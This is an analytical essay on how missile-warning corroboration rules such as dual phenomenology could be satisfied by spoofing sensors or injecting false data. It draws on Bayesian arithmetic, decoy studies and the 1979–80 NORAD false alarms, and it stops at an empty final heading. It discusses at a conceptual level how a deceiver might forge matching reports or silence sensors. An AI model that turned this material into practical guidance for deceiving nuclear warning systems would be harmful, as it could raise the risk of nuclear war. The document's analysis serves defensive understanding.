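# Spoofing several sensors at once to satisfy automated corroboration rules in missile warning

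## How corroboration rules work and why deception differs from error

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, communication links and command posts that a state uses to detect, within minutes, whether ballistic missiles are flying towards it. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China now has both infrared satellites and large warning radars. The satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later, once they have risen above the horizon. In the United States, the reports go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, and then to the President. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that only the President could order the launch of the country's land-based Minuteman missiles.

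Both kinds of sensor raise false alarms, so operators apply a corroboration rule, which requires two or more sources to report the same event before anyone treats the warning as confirmed. The American version, dual phenomenology, calls for two sensor types that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Such a rule screens out accidental false alarms well. Whether it also stops someone who knows the rule and sets out to satisfy it is a separate question, and fairly simple probability provides much of the answer.

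### The job and the clock

US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, set out how missile warning works in a 2011 instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the released text. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone, and notification means getting the result to the command centres. Operators can trade sensitivity against false reports, but according to the instruction the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders have deliberately accepted more false reports in exchange for speed when warning of short-range missiles in a theatre of war, but for an attack on North America they want both speed and near-certainty.

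There is little time to get both. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, put the American timeline at 30 minutes. The launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, the call to the President and the decision. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, estimated how much time remains for the decision itself. Their best guesses are that an American president facing land-based missiles has about 20 minutes if he acts on early warning and about 15 if he waits for more evidence. Against missiles from submarines, he has about three minutes if he acts on early warning and almost nothing if he waits. The ranges around these guesses are wide.

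At a correlation centre, crews and computers match reports from different sensors and combine them into one warning. A channel is any separate path by which evidence reaches the person or machine that judges it, and counting channels takes some care. Hayes describes how the American system sends each event message over several links in parallel, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one built to survive an attack. Software at the correlation centre then discards the duplicate. This protects against a broken link but not against a satellite that is wrong, because two copies of one satellite's message are still one observation.

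### The arithmetic of accidents

Suppose two sensors watch for the same attack, and each raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 eight-hour watches, or about once a year. If their errors are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, the chance of both raising a false alarm in the same watch is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A false confirmation would then occur about once in 900 years.

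A common cause is a single fault or act that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together, such as a bug in software that both sensors use. If 1 percent of each sensor's errors have a common cause, it occurs in 1/1,000 × 1/100 of all watches, or 10 in a million. The other errors still coincide by chance in about one watch in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million, or one false confirmation in some 83 years. The 99 percent of each sensor's errors that remain independent account for only about one eleventh of the false confirmations.

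With a third sensor, independent errors would coincide only once in a billion watches. But if the same common cause also affects the third sensor, the joint rate falls only from 11 in a million to 10. The 1 percent is an illustration, not a measurement of any real warning system, but with other values too, a common cause soon accounts for most joint errors, and adding more sensors of the same kind does little to reduce them.

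Military corroboration rules are mostly secret, but astronomers have published one that works in much the same way. Scholberg's *SNEWS* describes a prototype network of neutrino detectors that watch for an exploding star in our galaxy. Each detector sends a time-stamped message to a central server, which raises an alarm if two different detectors report within 10 seconds of each other. A single detector's alarm would need a human check first, but Scholberg argued that requiring agreement adds so much confidence that a fully automatic alert might be possible.

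The target was one false alert per century. If two detectors each give one false alarm a week, their false alarms will fall within 10 seconds of each other about once in 580 years. Four detectors form six pairs, which shortens the interval to just under a century, so Scholberg found the weekly rate acceptable only with fewer than four detectors or a rule that three must agree. These figures assume that the false alarms are uncorrelated, which Scholberg acknowledged, adding that the group was looking into correlated ones.

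The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) raises the same concern about dual phenomenology. Messages from two sources may not be entirely independent, and both can carry the same systematic error, unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty in each source comes from.

### What a deceiver does to the arithmetic

A deceiver can create a false agreement by two broad methods. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a counterfeit signal so that it reports something false. False data injection alters measurements or messages after the sensor has made them, so that the false values agree with one another. (Falcone and colleagues also use "spoofing" for false data injection.) Either method gives the deceiver a controlled channel, one whose content the deceiver can determine.

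Two forged reports follow from one decision, so if the deceiver is competent, the second is almost certain once the first has appeared. Multiplying small error rates is therefore no use for assessing deception. The crew at the correlation centre needs to know how probable a real attack is, given that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule addresses this by weighing each explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how likely it was to produce the evidence.

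Let a real attack and a competent deception each have prior odds of 1 in 100,000 in a given period, and let both trip every sensor. Let accidental agreement between two sensors have odds of 1 in a million. Write a, d and e for the three. Since each of them produces the full alarm, the rule reduces to

P(attack | alarm) = a / (a + d + e) = 10 / (10 + 10 + 1) ≈ 48 percent.

Without the deceiver the same alarm would be real with a probability of 10/11, or 91 percent.

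Adding a third sensor that the deceiver also controls reduces e, the probability that errors alone trigger every sensor, to almost nothing, but leaves d, the probability of a deception, unchanged. The probability that a corroborated warning reflects a real attack therefore rises towards a / (a + d), where a is the probability of an attack, and no number of additional controlled sensors can raise it further. This ceiling depends only on how likely an attack is compared with a deception. It is 50 percent if the two are equally likely, 91 percent if deceptions are ten times rarer than attacks, and 9 percent if they are ten times more common.

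A sensor outside the deceiver's control is another matter. Suppose that it detects 99 real attacks in 100 and errs once in 1,000 periods.

| Evidence | Probability of a real attack, no deceiver | Probability of a real attack, deception as likely as attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors report an attack | 91% | 48% |
| A third sensor, open to the deceiver, agrees | 99.99% | 50% |
| A third sensor, closed to the deceiver, agrees | 99.99% | 99.9% |
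| A third sensor, closed to the deceiver, reports nothing | 9% | 0.9% |

The outside sensor does not have to be very accurate. One that misses a fifth of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one period out of 20 would raise the 48 percent to 94 if it also reported an attack, or lower it to 16 if it did not. A flawless sensor under the deceiver's control moves it by two points. Intelligence officers have a related principle from wartime deception, called Jones's Lemma.

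The crew may not be sure which sensors are beyond the deceiver's reach. If there is a one in ten chance that the deceiver has also reached the good third sensor, its agreement brings the probability of a real attack to about 91 percent instead of 99.9. This reasoning also requires somebody to know which sensor reported what, which is difficult where software merges the data into a single assessment. Richter and Tom (2026) raise this problem about Chinese research on missile warning in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

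None of these priors is a real estimate. Deception differs from error partly because nobody has a trustworthy figure for d. In the formula, however, a deceiver occupies the same place as a common cause. With no deceiver and the earlier common-cause rate of 11 in a million, the probability that the alarm is real is again 48 percent. Based on the formula alone, engineers might treat deception as one more common cause.

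The one-in-a-million figure measures how well a corroboration rule handles accidents and gives almost no information about how it would perform against an opponent. Engineers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by testing, but the rate of deception depends on the aims and abilities of people who want to keep them secret. Adding a third sensor with different software protects against a fault in the software the other two share, but a deceiver who learns about the third sensor can target it too. A deceiver can also wait for a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack, whereas faults are not timed to coincide with one.

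Agreement can itself be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied Bayes' rule to cases where a hidden failure affects every observation. One of their examples is a police identity parade. In the experiment from which they took their figures, 48 percent of witnesses failed to pick out a culprit who was present. If 1 parade in 100 is so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95. With one bad parade in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three, because witnesses at a properly run parade would probably have disagreed by then. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant condemned by all the judges went free.

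The effect is milder in the missile example because the example assumes that a real attack trips every sensor. Real sensors sometimes miss launches. If each has a 5 percent chance of missing a real launch, and a forgery always trips all of them, then the probability that an attack is real when ten sensors agree is only 37 percent. It would be unwise to rely on perfect agreement as a sign of forgery, since a deceiver who knows the same mathematics can leave one sensor blank.

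### Three places to make a false agreement

Sensor reports can falsely agree because of the physical event, the sensors' inputs, or the transmission of the reports to the correlation centre. Using sensors that rely on different physics protects against these three causes to very different degrees.

A deceiver can stage a real physical event. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, mentions that terrorists might launch a rocket resembling an American or Russian one to fool the system. A rocket is hot and reflects radar, so infrared and radar sensors would both report it correctly, and the error would be in how people interpreted it. Requiring two sensors that rely on different physics therefore gives no protection here. The deceiver would need a suitable rocket in a suitable place, though, and Barrett cites earlier work suggesting that nuclear terrorism is an unlikely trigger for a false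 alarm compared with other events.

At the sensor's input, the deceiver feeds each instrument a counterfeit signal. Dual phenomenology is useful here because a signal that imitates a rocket plume to an infrared satellite has no effect on a radar. The deceiver needs two separate forgeries that match in time, place and direction of flight.

Infrared detections and radar tracks both leave the sensors as messages. Someone who can write false messages at the correlation centre, or on a link that carries both reports, can fake the two together without physically deceiving either sensor. Barrett points out that the two-sensor check does not stop false alarms that arise outside the satellites and radars, such as the false attack warning caused by a faulty computer chip at NORAD in 1980.

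On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory with sites in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded what turned out to be the first gravitational wave ever observed. According to Evans, in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, many if not all of the scientists who knew of the signal assumed it was a fake, although two distant instruments agreed. They had good reason, because LIGO regularly plants test signals in its own detectors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how actuators push the detectors' test masses to imitate a passing wave. Evans listed the other explanations physicists had to consider: an outside disturbance at both sites, a fault or hack in the hardware, a signal slipped into the control system, and false data added afterwards.

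Each detector records its main signal at more than 30 points along the processing chain. To check the control system, Evans used the light-sensor readings at the start of the chain to calculate what every later recording should contain, then compared the results with the actual recordings. Evans found that nothing had been added along the way. When the team planted a fake signal in the control system to test the method, the mismatch was obvious.

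A second planted fake is more instructive for missile warning. The team used a calibration device that pushes on the optics from outside the control loop, much as a real wave would. Every recording along the chain then matched the calculation perfectly, and the fake showed up only in a separate channel that monitors the calibration device. Checking a chain of data for consistency can expose a forgery that enters partway along, but not one that enters before the first measurement.

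In *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, Evans (2015) did not rule out a faked signal, but said it would have required an internal conspiracy of LIGO's most knowledgeable people. The slides are dated 24 October, almost six weeks after the signal, whereas a missile-warning crew would have to make a similar judgment in minutes.

### Silencing a source

A deceiver can also do the opposite and stop a source from reporting, so that a real attack goes unconfirmed. Falcone and colleagues think hiding missiles would appeal to a major nuclear power that wants its first strike to arrive before the other side can respond, while inventing them would appeal more to a weaker state or a terrorist group that hopes to start a war between others.

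A corroboration rule can make faking an attack harder than hiding one. If two sensors must agree, a deceiver must control both to fake an attack but silence only one to hide a real attack. In general, if a rule requires k sensors out of n to agree, a deceiver must control k of them to fake an attack and silence n − k + 1 to hide one. A two-out-of-three rule is more balanced because each task requires two sensors, but it needs an additional sensor. The same trade-off applies to accidental errors. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, a rule that requires both of two sensors to agree will miss about two in 100.

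Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, who reported that NORAD worried enough about saboteurs and jamming to count an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. This makes it harder to hide an attack by blinding a sensor, but it also means that a deceiver who wants a false alarm no longer has to forge every report. Knocking out a sensor would supply one of the indications, and is presumably easier than forging a report.

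## The American rule that satellites and radar must agree

The fullest public account of the American corroboration rule is US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. Strategic Command released a redacted copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes, the institute's director, published his analysis in July 2026. Under the instruction, commanders grade their warning coverage by how well the system can detect long-range missiles with both infrared and radar. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive for the Space Force units that run the sensors, describes satellites and radars as separate systems that each help to confirm an attack. Satellite reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

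Dual phenomenology can also refer to other pairs of sensors. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the National Defense University, gives infrared and nuclear-detonation sensors as its example. A nuclear flash at the end of an infrared track proves that the missile carried a nuclear weapon, which radar cannot do. But the flash occurs only when the weapon explodes, so a president who wants to launch before the warheads land has to rely on radar.

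According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), the United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, but current doctrine allows this only if both early-warning satellites and early-warning radars detect the attack. Meeting this condition does not itself launch missiles, because the President must still give the order. A deceiver who satisfied the rule would therefore still need people to believe the confirmed warning, which they would have only a few minutes to consider.

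### From launch to warning

Detection starts with the infrared satellites, which also pick up jet afterburners, wildfires and volcanoes. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado combine the satellites' data into event reports and send them on. Most of the missiles they see are real but threaten nobody in North America. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, and in some recent wars the combatants have fired hundreds in a day.

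A single satellite can measure the direction of a rocket's flame but not its distance. A second satellite in a different position provides another line of sight, and the rocket is where the two lines cross. Strategic Command calls this stereo coverage. Under its rules for the theatre warning service, which protects forces overseas from shorter-range missiles, an area counts as fully covered only if two satellites can see all of it. The same satellites also watch for attacks on North America. Stereo viewing helps to expose errors that affect only one satellite, such as glare from the sun, but both views are infrared, so two satellites that agree do not satisfy dual phenomenology.

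In the next step, discrimination, analysts use features such as the launch site and direction of flight to decide whether the missile could threaten North America, the sea within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces and allies. They put scheduled American and Canadian launches in a separate category, along with foreign launches that use American or Canadian test ranges.

By this time the satellites may have lost the missile. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000), in *Countermeasures*, explain that early-warning satellites can detect a missile only while its engines burn, during the first few minutes of flight. After that, radars have to find whatever the missile has released. In the missile-defence system they studied, the radars would use the satellites' rough estimate of the launch point and path to decide which part of the sky to search.

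For a long-range missile, the satellite generally detects the flame, the radar later detects an object coasting through space, and the correlation centre has to work out that one came from the other. Where satellite data guides the radar search, the sensors are a little less independent than you would expect from their different physics, because a false infrared report can make the radar crew expect an object in a particular place, even though it cannot put one on the radar screen.

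In 2011 the main warning radars stood at Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, with an older one at Cavalier in North Dakota. Crews at Buckley merge infrared data with other infrared data, but the radars remain a separate source. Sensor fusion would reduce the effect of noise and keep working if one sensor failed. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as deliberately sacrificing some of these benefits to keep a second, distinct way of identifying a missile.

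Notification is the last step. A group called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the evidence and makes a recommendation, and NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack. If the data links or the central computers fail, sensor crews read their reports aloud in a set format. Most events get no further than a routine discussion. According to Hayes, conferences to evaluate possible threats were four times as frequent in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, but only six led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference.

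Theatre units have a further safeguard called two-action release. An operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. The same operator takes both actions, unlike under the two-person rule. This prevents accidental releases, but an operator who believes a false signal will press twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may drop the second action.

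Strategic Command's coverage grades are fairly coarse. It rates a sensor type green if that type covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area. Two types that each covered exactly 75 percent would both be green, but they might overlap on as little as half of the area. Since the satellites cover the globe, gaps in radar coverage probably determine where the rule can work.

Some of these details are out of date, and newer instructions may have replaced the whole document. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which launched its first in 1970. The newer Space-Based Infrared System continues to provide missile warning while the Space Force prepares to field a replacement architecture. By 2022 the radars at Cape Cod and Clear were the same upgraded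 type as those at Beale and Thule. The requirement that satellites and radar agree seems to have outlasted these changes, since both the 2022 directive and *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* describe it.

### What a fake would have to reproduce

A deceiver who launches a real rocket produces matching infrared and radar evidence without having to fake either. The launch must still look like an attack, which depends on where the rocket starts, where it is heading and perhaps how many others are launched with it. Without a rocket, the deceiver must fake the evidence and make each piece consistent with the others.

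To fool the infrared satellites alone, a deceiver would have to fake a light that brightens, moves and fades like a rocket plume from two angles. If only one satellite reported a false point of light, the supposed rocket could be anywhere along that satellite's line of sight, but a second satellite covering the same area would see nothing there. The deceiver would have to give the second satellite a false light too, in a direction that makes the two lines of sight cross at a believable place and height. Both directions would then have to change in step as the supposed rocket climbed.

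The public documents show that natural sources such as aurora and solar glare can mislead an infrared sensor, but they do not show that anyone can produce a matched pair of counterfeit plumes.

A false radar track must move as a real missile would. Once a missile's engines stop, and while it is above the atmosphere, gravity almost entirely determines its path, so its position and velocity at one moment are enough to calculate where it has been and where it will go. The false track must follow a single path of this kind, appear above the radar's horizon at the right moment, and lead back to the launch point and time that the satellites reported. The deceiver has some room for error if the satellites' estimate is rough. But the radar's measurements must also be consistent with one another, and if two radars cover the same part of the sky, both should detect the object.

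Sessler and colleagues described electronic decoys, small devices that receive a radar's pulse and send back an imitation echo, and reproduced a drawing of one from a 1984 US Navy briefing. The decoys would need little power because they transmit on whatever frequency the radar uses. However, a real missile carries them and gives them their ballistic path. A deceiver without a rocket would have to imitate the path as well as the echo.

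A false message on a data link must give a launch point, time and track that agree with the other reports, in a form the software will accept, but it requires no flame or object in the sky. The communications software in the 2011 instruction records messages and takes account of their age. If a link also authenticates messages, each one carries a code that only someone with a secret key can compute, so the deceiver would need the key or control of a machine that uses it. In 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD caused false attack data to reach crews without any sensor being fooled.

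Parallel links provide no check on such a message, because the software discards the second copy. Talking to the sensor crew is more useful, because the forgery would probably fail if the crew had sent no such report, unless the deceiver had also put the false attack on their screens.

### Decoys that mislead infrared and radar together

Missile defence is a well-developed public example of misleading both kinds of sensor at once. Sessler and colleagues, a group of 11 physicists and engineers working with the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the system that the United States then planned to build against a small number of long-range missiles. Its interceptors were supposed to strike warheads in space, so the system had to distinguish the warheads from everything else that the missiles released.

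Sessler and colleagues thought that anti-simulation, which disguises the warhead as a decoy, could be more effective than making lightweight copies of the warhead. The attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releases it with many empty balloons. Radar waves cannot pass through the metal to reveal which balloon is full, and the attacker can control the balloons' temperatures to confuse infrared sensors. The balloons need not be identical, because if each is slightly different, the one with the warhead does not stand out.

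This works in space because there is no air to slow the light balloons more than the heavy one. When the balloons re-enter the atmosphere, the empty ones fall behind, but by then it may be too late to intercept the warhead. Sessler and colleagues gave the example of ten missiles that release two warheads and 500 decoys against a defence with 250 interceptors. The defence would have less than a 50 percent chance of hitting each warhead, and less than a 25 percent chance of hitting both.

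The study relied on physics and open literature and did not test the balloons against the finished system. But the basic technology was already in use in the 1960s, when the United States put metal-coated balloons 3.7 metres across into orbit to measure the density of the upper atmosphere. In 1999, American intelligence agencies judged that simple balloon decoys were readily available to countries developing long-range missiles. The first two interception tests each included one balloon.

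A decoy balloon can mislead infrared sensors and radar together because it is a real object that both can observe, so the deceiver does not have to coordinate two fake signals. But these decoys hide a warhead within a real attack. The early-warning satellites have already detected the missile's flame and correctly reported it. The balloons are meant to mislead the equipment that later tracks and intercepts warheads, and they do not create a false launch for the satellites to detect.

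To hide a warhead, an attacker only has to leave the defence unsure which object to hit. Sessler and colleagues noted that defeating one type of sensor is sometimes enough, for instance if the interceptor's infrared seeker cannot find a warhead that radar is still tracking. To fake an attack, however, the attacker has to make it register on both infrared sensors and radar.

Decoys might still make a small attack look larger. Sessler and colleagues expected even the upgraded early-warning radars to have very limited ability to distinguish warheads from decoys, so a few missiles could look like many warheads on radar. The satellites would provide a partial check because they would have seen only a few launches. That would put a limit on the estimated number of missiles, but not of warheads, since one missile can carry several.

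### What agreement costs

If two sensors each detect 95 percent of real events and their misses are independent, both will detect the same event about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The table adds a third sensor of the same quality and uses the earlier false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 watches for each sensor.

| Rule for issuing a report | Real events reported | Real events reported with one sensor out of action | Accidental false reports |
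|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 99.8% | 95% | About 2 in 1,000 watches |
| Both of two sensors | 90% | None | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.3% | 90% | About 3 in a million |
| All three sensors | 86% | None | 1 in a billion |

Requiring all three sensors to agree produces the fewest false reports but misses about one real event in seven. Insiders in the American nuclear-detonation programme call this "the silent sensor syndrome", according to Nuño and Standley. Individual sensors may detect an explosion, but the ground software doesn't report it because too few agree. The programme then has to buy more sensors to make up for the lost detections.

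Nuño and Standley blamed this partly on a conflict of interest. Some of the companies that supplied the sensors and ground equipment also did the systems engineering, so they helped decide how much equipment the programme needed. Nuño and Standley wanted an engineer with no financial stake in the hardware. Their example concerns detonation sensors, but the arithmetic also applies to infrared and radar.

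The loss matters most in a small attack. If each missile has an independent 90 percent chance of confirmation, a single missile will go unconfirmed one time in ten, but at least one of ten missiles is almost certain to be confirmed. Assuming independence is generous, because a radar that is out of service will miss every missile in its area, and none of them will be confirmed however many launches the satellites detect.

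A deceiver could exploit the silent sensor problem in stages, starting by causing repeated false alarms on one sensor. None would satisfy the rule, so the rule would appear to be working well. But crews might come to regard a report from that sensor alone as a nuisance, and engineers might respond by requiring more sensors to agree. Raising the requirement from two sensors to three would cut detection from 90 to 86 percent and give the deceiver another sensor whose silence could block a report. Nuño and Standley warned that operators would hesitate to declare an emergency after false alarms that an enemy had secretly arranged.

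The deceiver could then silence or weaken one sensor during a real attack. A complete outage is likely to attract attention, because theatre units must immediately report a capability change they expect to last more than two minutes, and NORAD has sometimes counted an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. A partial loss is harder to notice because both sensors keep running. If interference reduced one sensor's detection rate from 95 to 60 percent, the pair would confirm only 57 percent of events.

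The unconfirmed report would still exist, and somebody could act on it, but they might not. On 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, checked their equipment for faults and told headquarters, which replied that the aircraft were friendly bombers. The aircraft were in fact Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Nuño and Standley retell the episode to show how readily people accept a harmless explanation for something they consider unlikely. They feared that an enemy could deliberately supply such an explanation, for example by persuading crews that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite.

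Shaping a warhead to hide it from radar is less effective against early-warning radars than against the short-wavelength radars planned for missile defence. Sessler and colleagues estimated that careful shaping could shrink a warhead's echo by a factor of about 10,000 on the missile-defence radars, and by a factor of ten or more on the early-warning radars. The difference arises because the early-warning radars use a wavelength of about two thirds of a metre, which is close to the size of the warhead.

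Waiting for agreement also takes time. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* examines weapons that enter orbit but come down before circling the Earth once. American radars would detect such a weapon later than a missile on the usual path, which would limit how early the President could order a launch. In the cases the paper considers, the President would still have enough time to order one, so an attacker could not count on preventing retaliation. But the delay would leave less time to judge whether the confirmed warning was genuine.

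### Theatre warning accepts more false reports

Strategic Command repeatedly insists that warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". Hayes considers this unrealistic and possibly delusional, because real information usually arrives degraded. Theatre commanders put speed first and use what the instruction calls "assured" warning, because a short-range missile may land before a second type of sensor can confirm it.

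In 2011 the army had ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly and passed warnings to nearby forces. The unit that detected a launch opened a voice conference and reported the country of origin and, where local rules required it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center listened in, judged whether the event was real, and passed on a worst-case account together with anything it knew to be false. A unit that sent a false report had to cancel it at once by data message and by voice. If a unit accidentally reported the same missile twice under different track numbers, which could make one launch look like two, it had to cancel one of the reports.

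This trade-off is reasonable when a false alarm mainly sends soldiers to shelter. It is also easier to exploit, since a fake infrared signal might trigger a warning before anyone checks it against radar. The theatre service is formally separate from the system that warns of attacks on North America, but they share satellites and some ground equipment, and Hayes worries that false reports could spread from one to the other. In the 1980s, experts took some comfort in a loose chain of regional commands that might have contained a local error. Hayes thinks today's centralised system could amplify such an error within minutes.

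A theatre alarm would not by itself satisfy dual phenomenology for an attack on North America, because the homeland radars would detect no incoming missiles. It could, however, make leaders expect such an attack. In the earlier example, a real attack and a deception were equally likely beforehand, and an alarm from two sensors had a 48 percent chance of being real. If a false theatre warning convinced the crew that an attack was now ten times more likely, they would raise that estimate to 90 percent. If they also realised that deception had become ten times more likely, their estimate would be only about 50 percent.

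## False attack data inside the warning network

In November 1979 and June 1980, American command posts received warnings of large Soviet missile attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. Both times the false data came from computers at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, which processed the sensors' reports and sent the results to other command posts. Both alarms were accidental, but an intruder who wanted to fake an attack might target the same part of the network. Declassified documents describe in some detail how the staff worked out that the data was false.

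### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter, which said the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. A later summary by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the total as 1,400. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid.

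Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the simulation included hundreds of artificial launch messages from both radars and satellites. If so, it supplied both kinds of evidence that dual phenomenology requires without spoofing any sensor. Smith, a public affairs writer for an Air Force space wing, is not wholly reliable on the incident. He says the command centres notified the President, but Brown told Carter that nobody had convened the conference that would have included the President.

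Data from the real sensors exposed the error. Some of it went directly to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers at both places had noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning centre also contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack. People had been sceptical from the start because tension between Washington and Moscow was low.

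Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same figure. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to rule out an attack. Either time could be too long in an attack from submarines, when a president would have about three minutes to decide, by Barrett and colleagues' best guess. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, the latter without the President, but no nuclear-armed bombers moved.

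The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software testing NORAD's computers somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. It calls the newspaper account, that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. If investigators with full access to the machines could not explain the error in four months, a crew would have little hope of identifying an intruder in a few minutes.

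NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Before the facility opened, test data entered the live system as real twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar in California mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position.

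Staff caught both errors immediately. For the second test, NORAD kept a voice line open throughout and had given everyone concerned 72 hours' notice, which a deceiver would not give. Both errors also began at sensor sites, so a NORAD officer who checked only the site's data would have found that it agreed with the warning.

### Random twos in a routine message

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the June 1980 alarms to a faulty chip in the device that prepared NORAD's test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland so that the three posts could check that their lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the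 number of missiles would go. The chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper, supplies some of the missing details. The table gives the number of threatening missiles shown on each post's display.

| | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie | NORAD |
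|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 for six seconds | None | 9,000, briefly | None |
| 3 June, first alarm | 2, then 200 | None | None | None |
| 3 June, six minutes later | 2,020 | None | None | None |
| 3 June, 12 minutes after the first alarm | Unclear | 200, then 220 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

NORAD's screens stayed empty because their data bypassed the faulty device. NORAD could truthfully tell the other posts that it saw no attack, but it could not see what it was sending them. The research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which reconstructed the alarms from the declassified papers, points out that stray twos do not quite explain the 6 or the 9,000.

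The alarm on 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. Two minutes later, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported all clear at 2:28, and the crews soon shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on SAC's display, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a routine conference at 2:39, and NORAD judged the data false a minute later.

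Ten minutes after calling the conference, the duty officer nevertheless raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. In response, the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false display and nearly half an hour after NORAD's first all clear.

Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer had raised the alert to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* considers this explanation far too generous. If every command post was already convinced that the data was false, the officer could have ended the incident without calling in more senior people. The delay suggests that the staff followed their checklists because the checklists had no provision for a display they did not trust. This seems the better explanation, although the surviving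 accounts disagree about who called whom and when.

Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, tells a story in his memoirs that may be about the same night. Odom, a military aide at the White House, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that the rest of the warning network showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better, and Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference.

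The error came back on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to find the fault. The software trap that engineers had installed to catch it failed. SAC reacted as it had on 3 June, sending crews to their aircraft, and stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had reported after about three minutes that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC's reaction prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war.

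### Clues that a deceiver could remove

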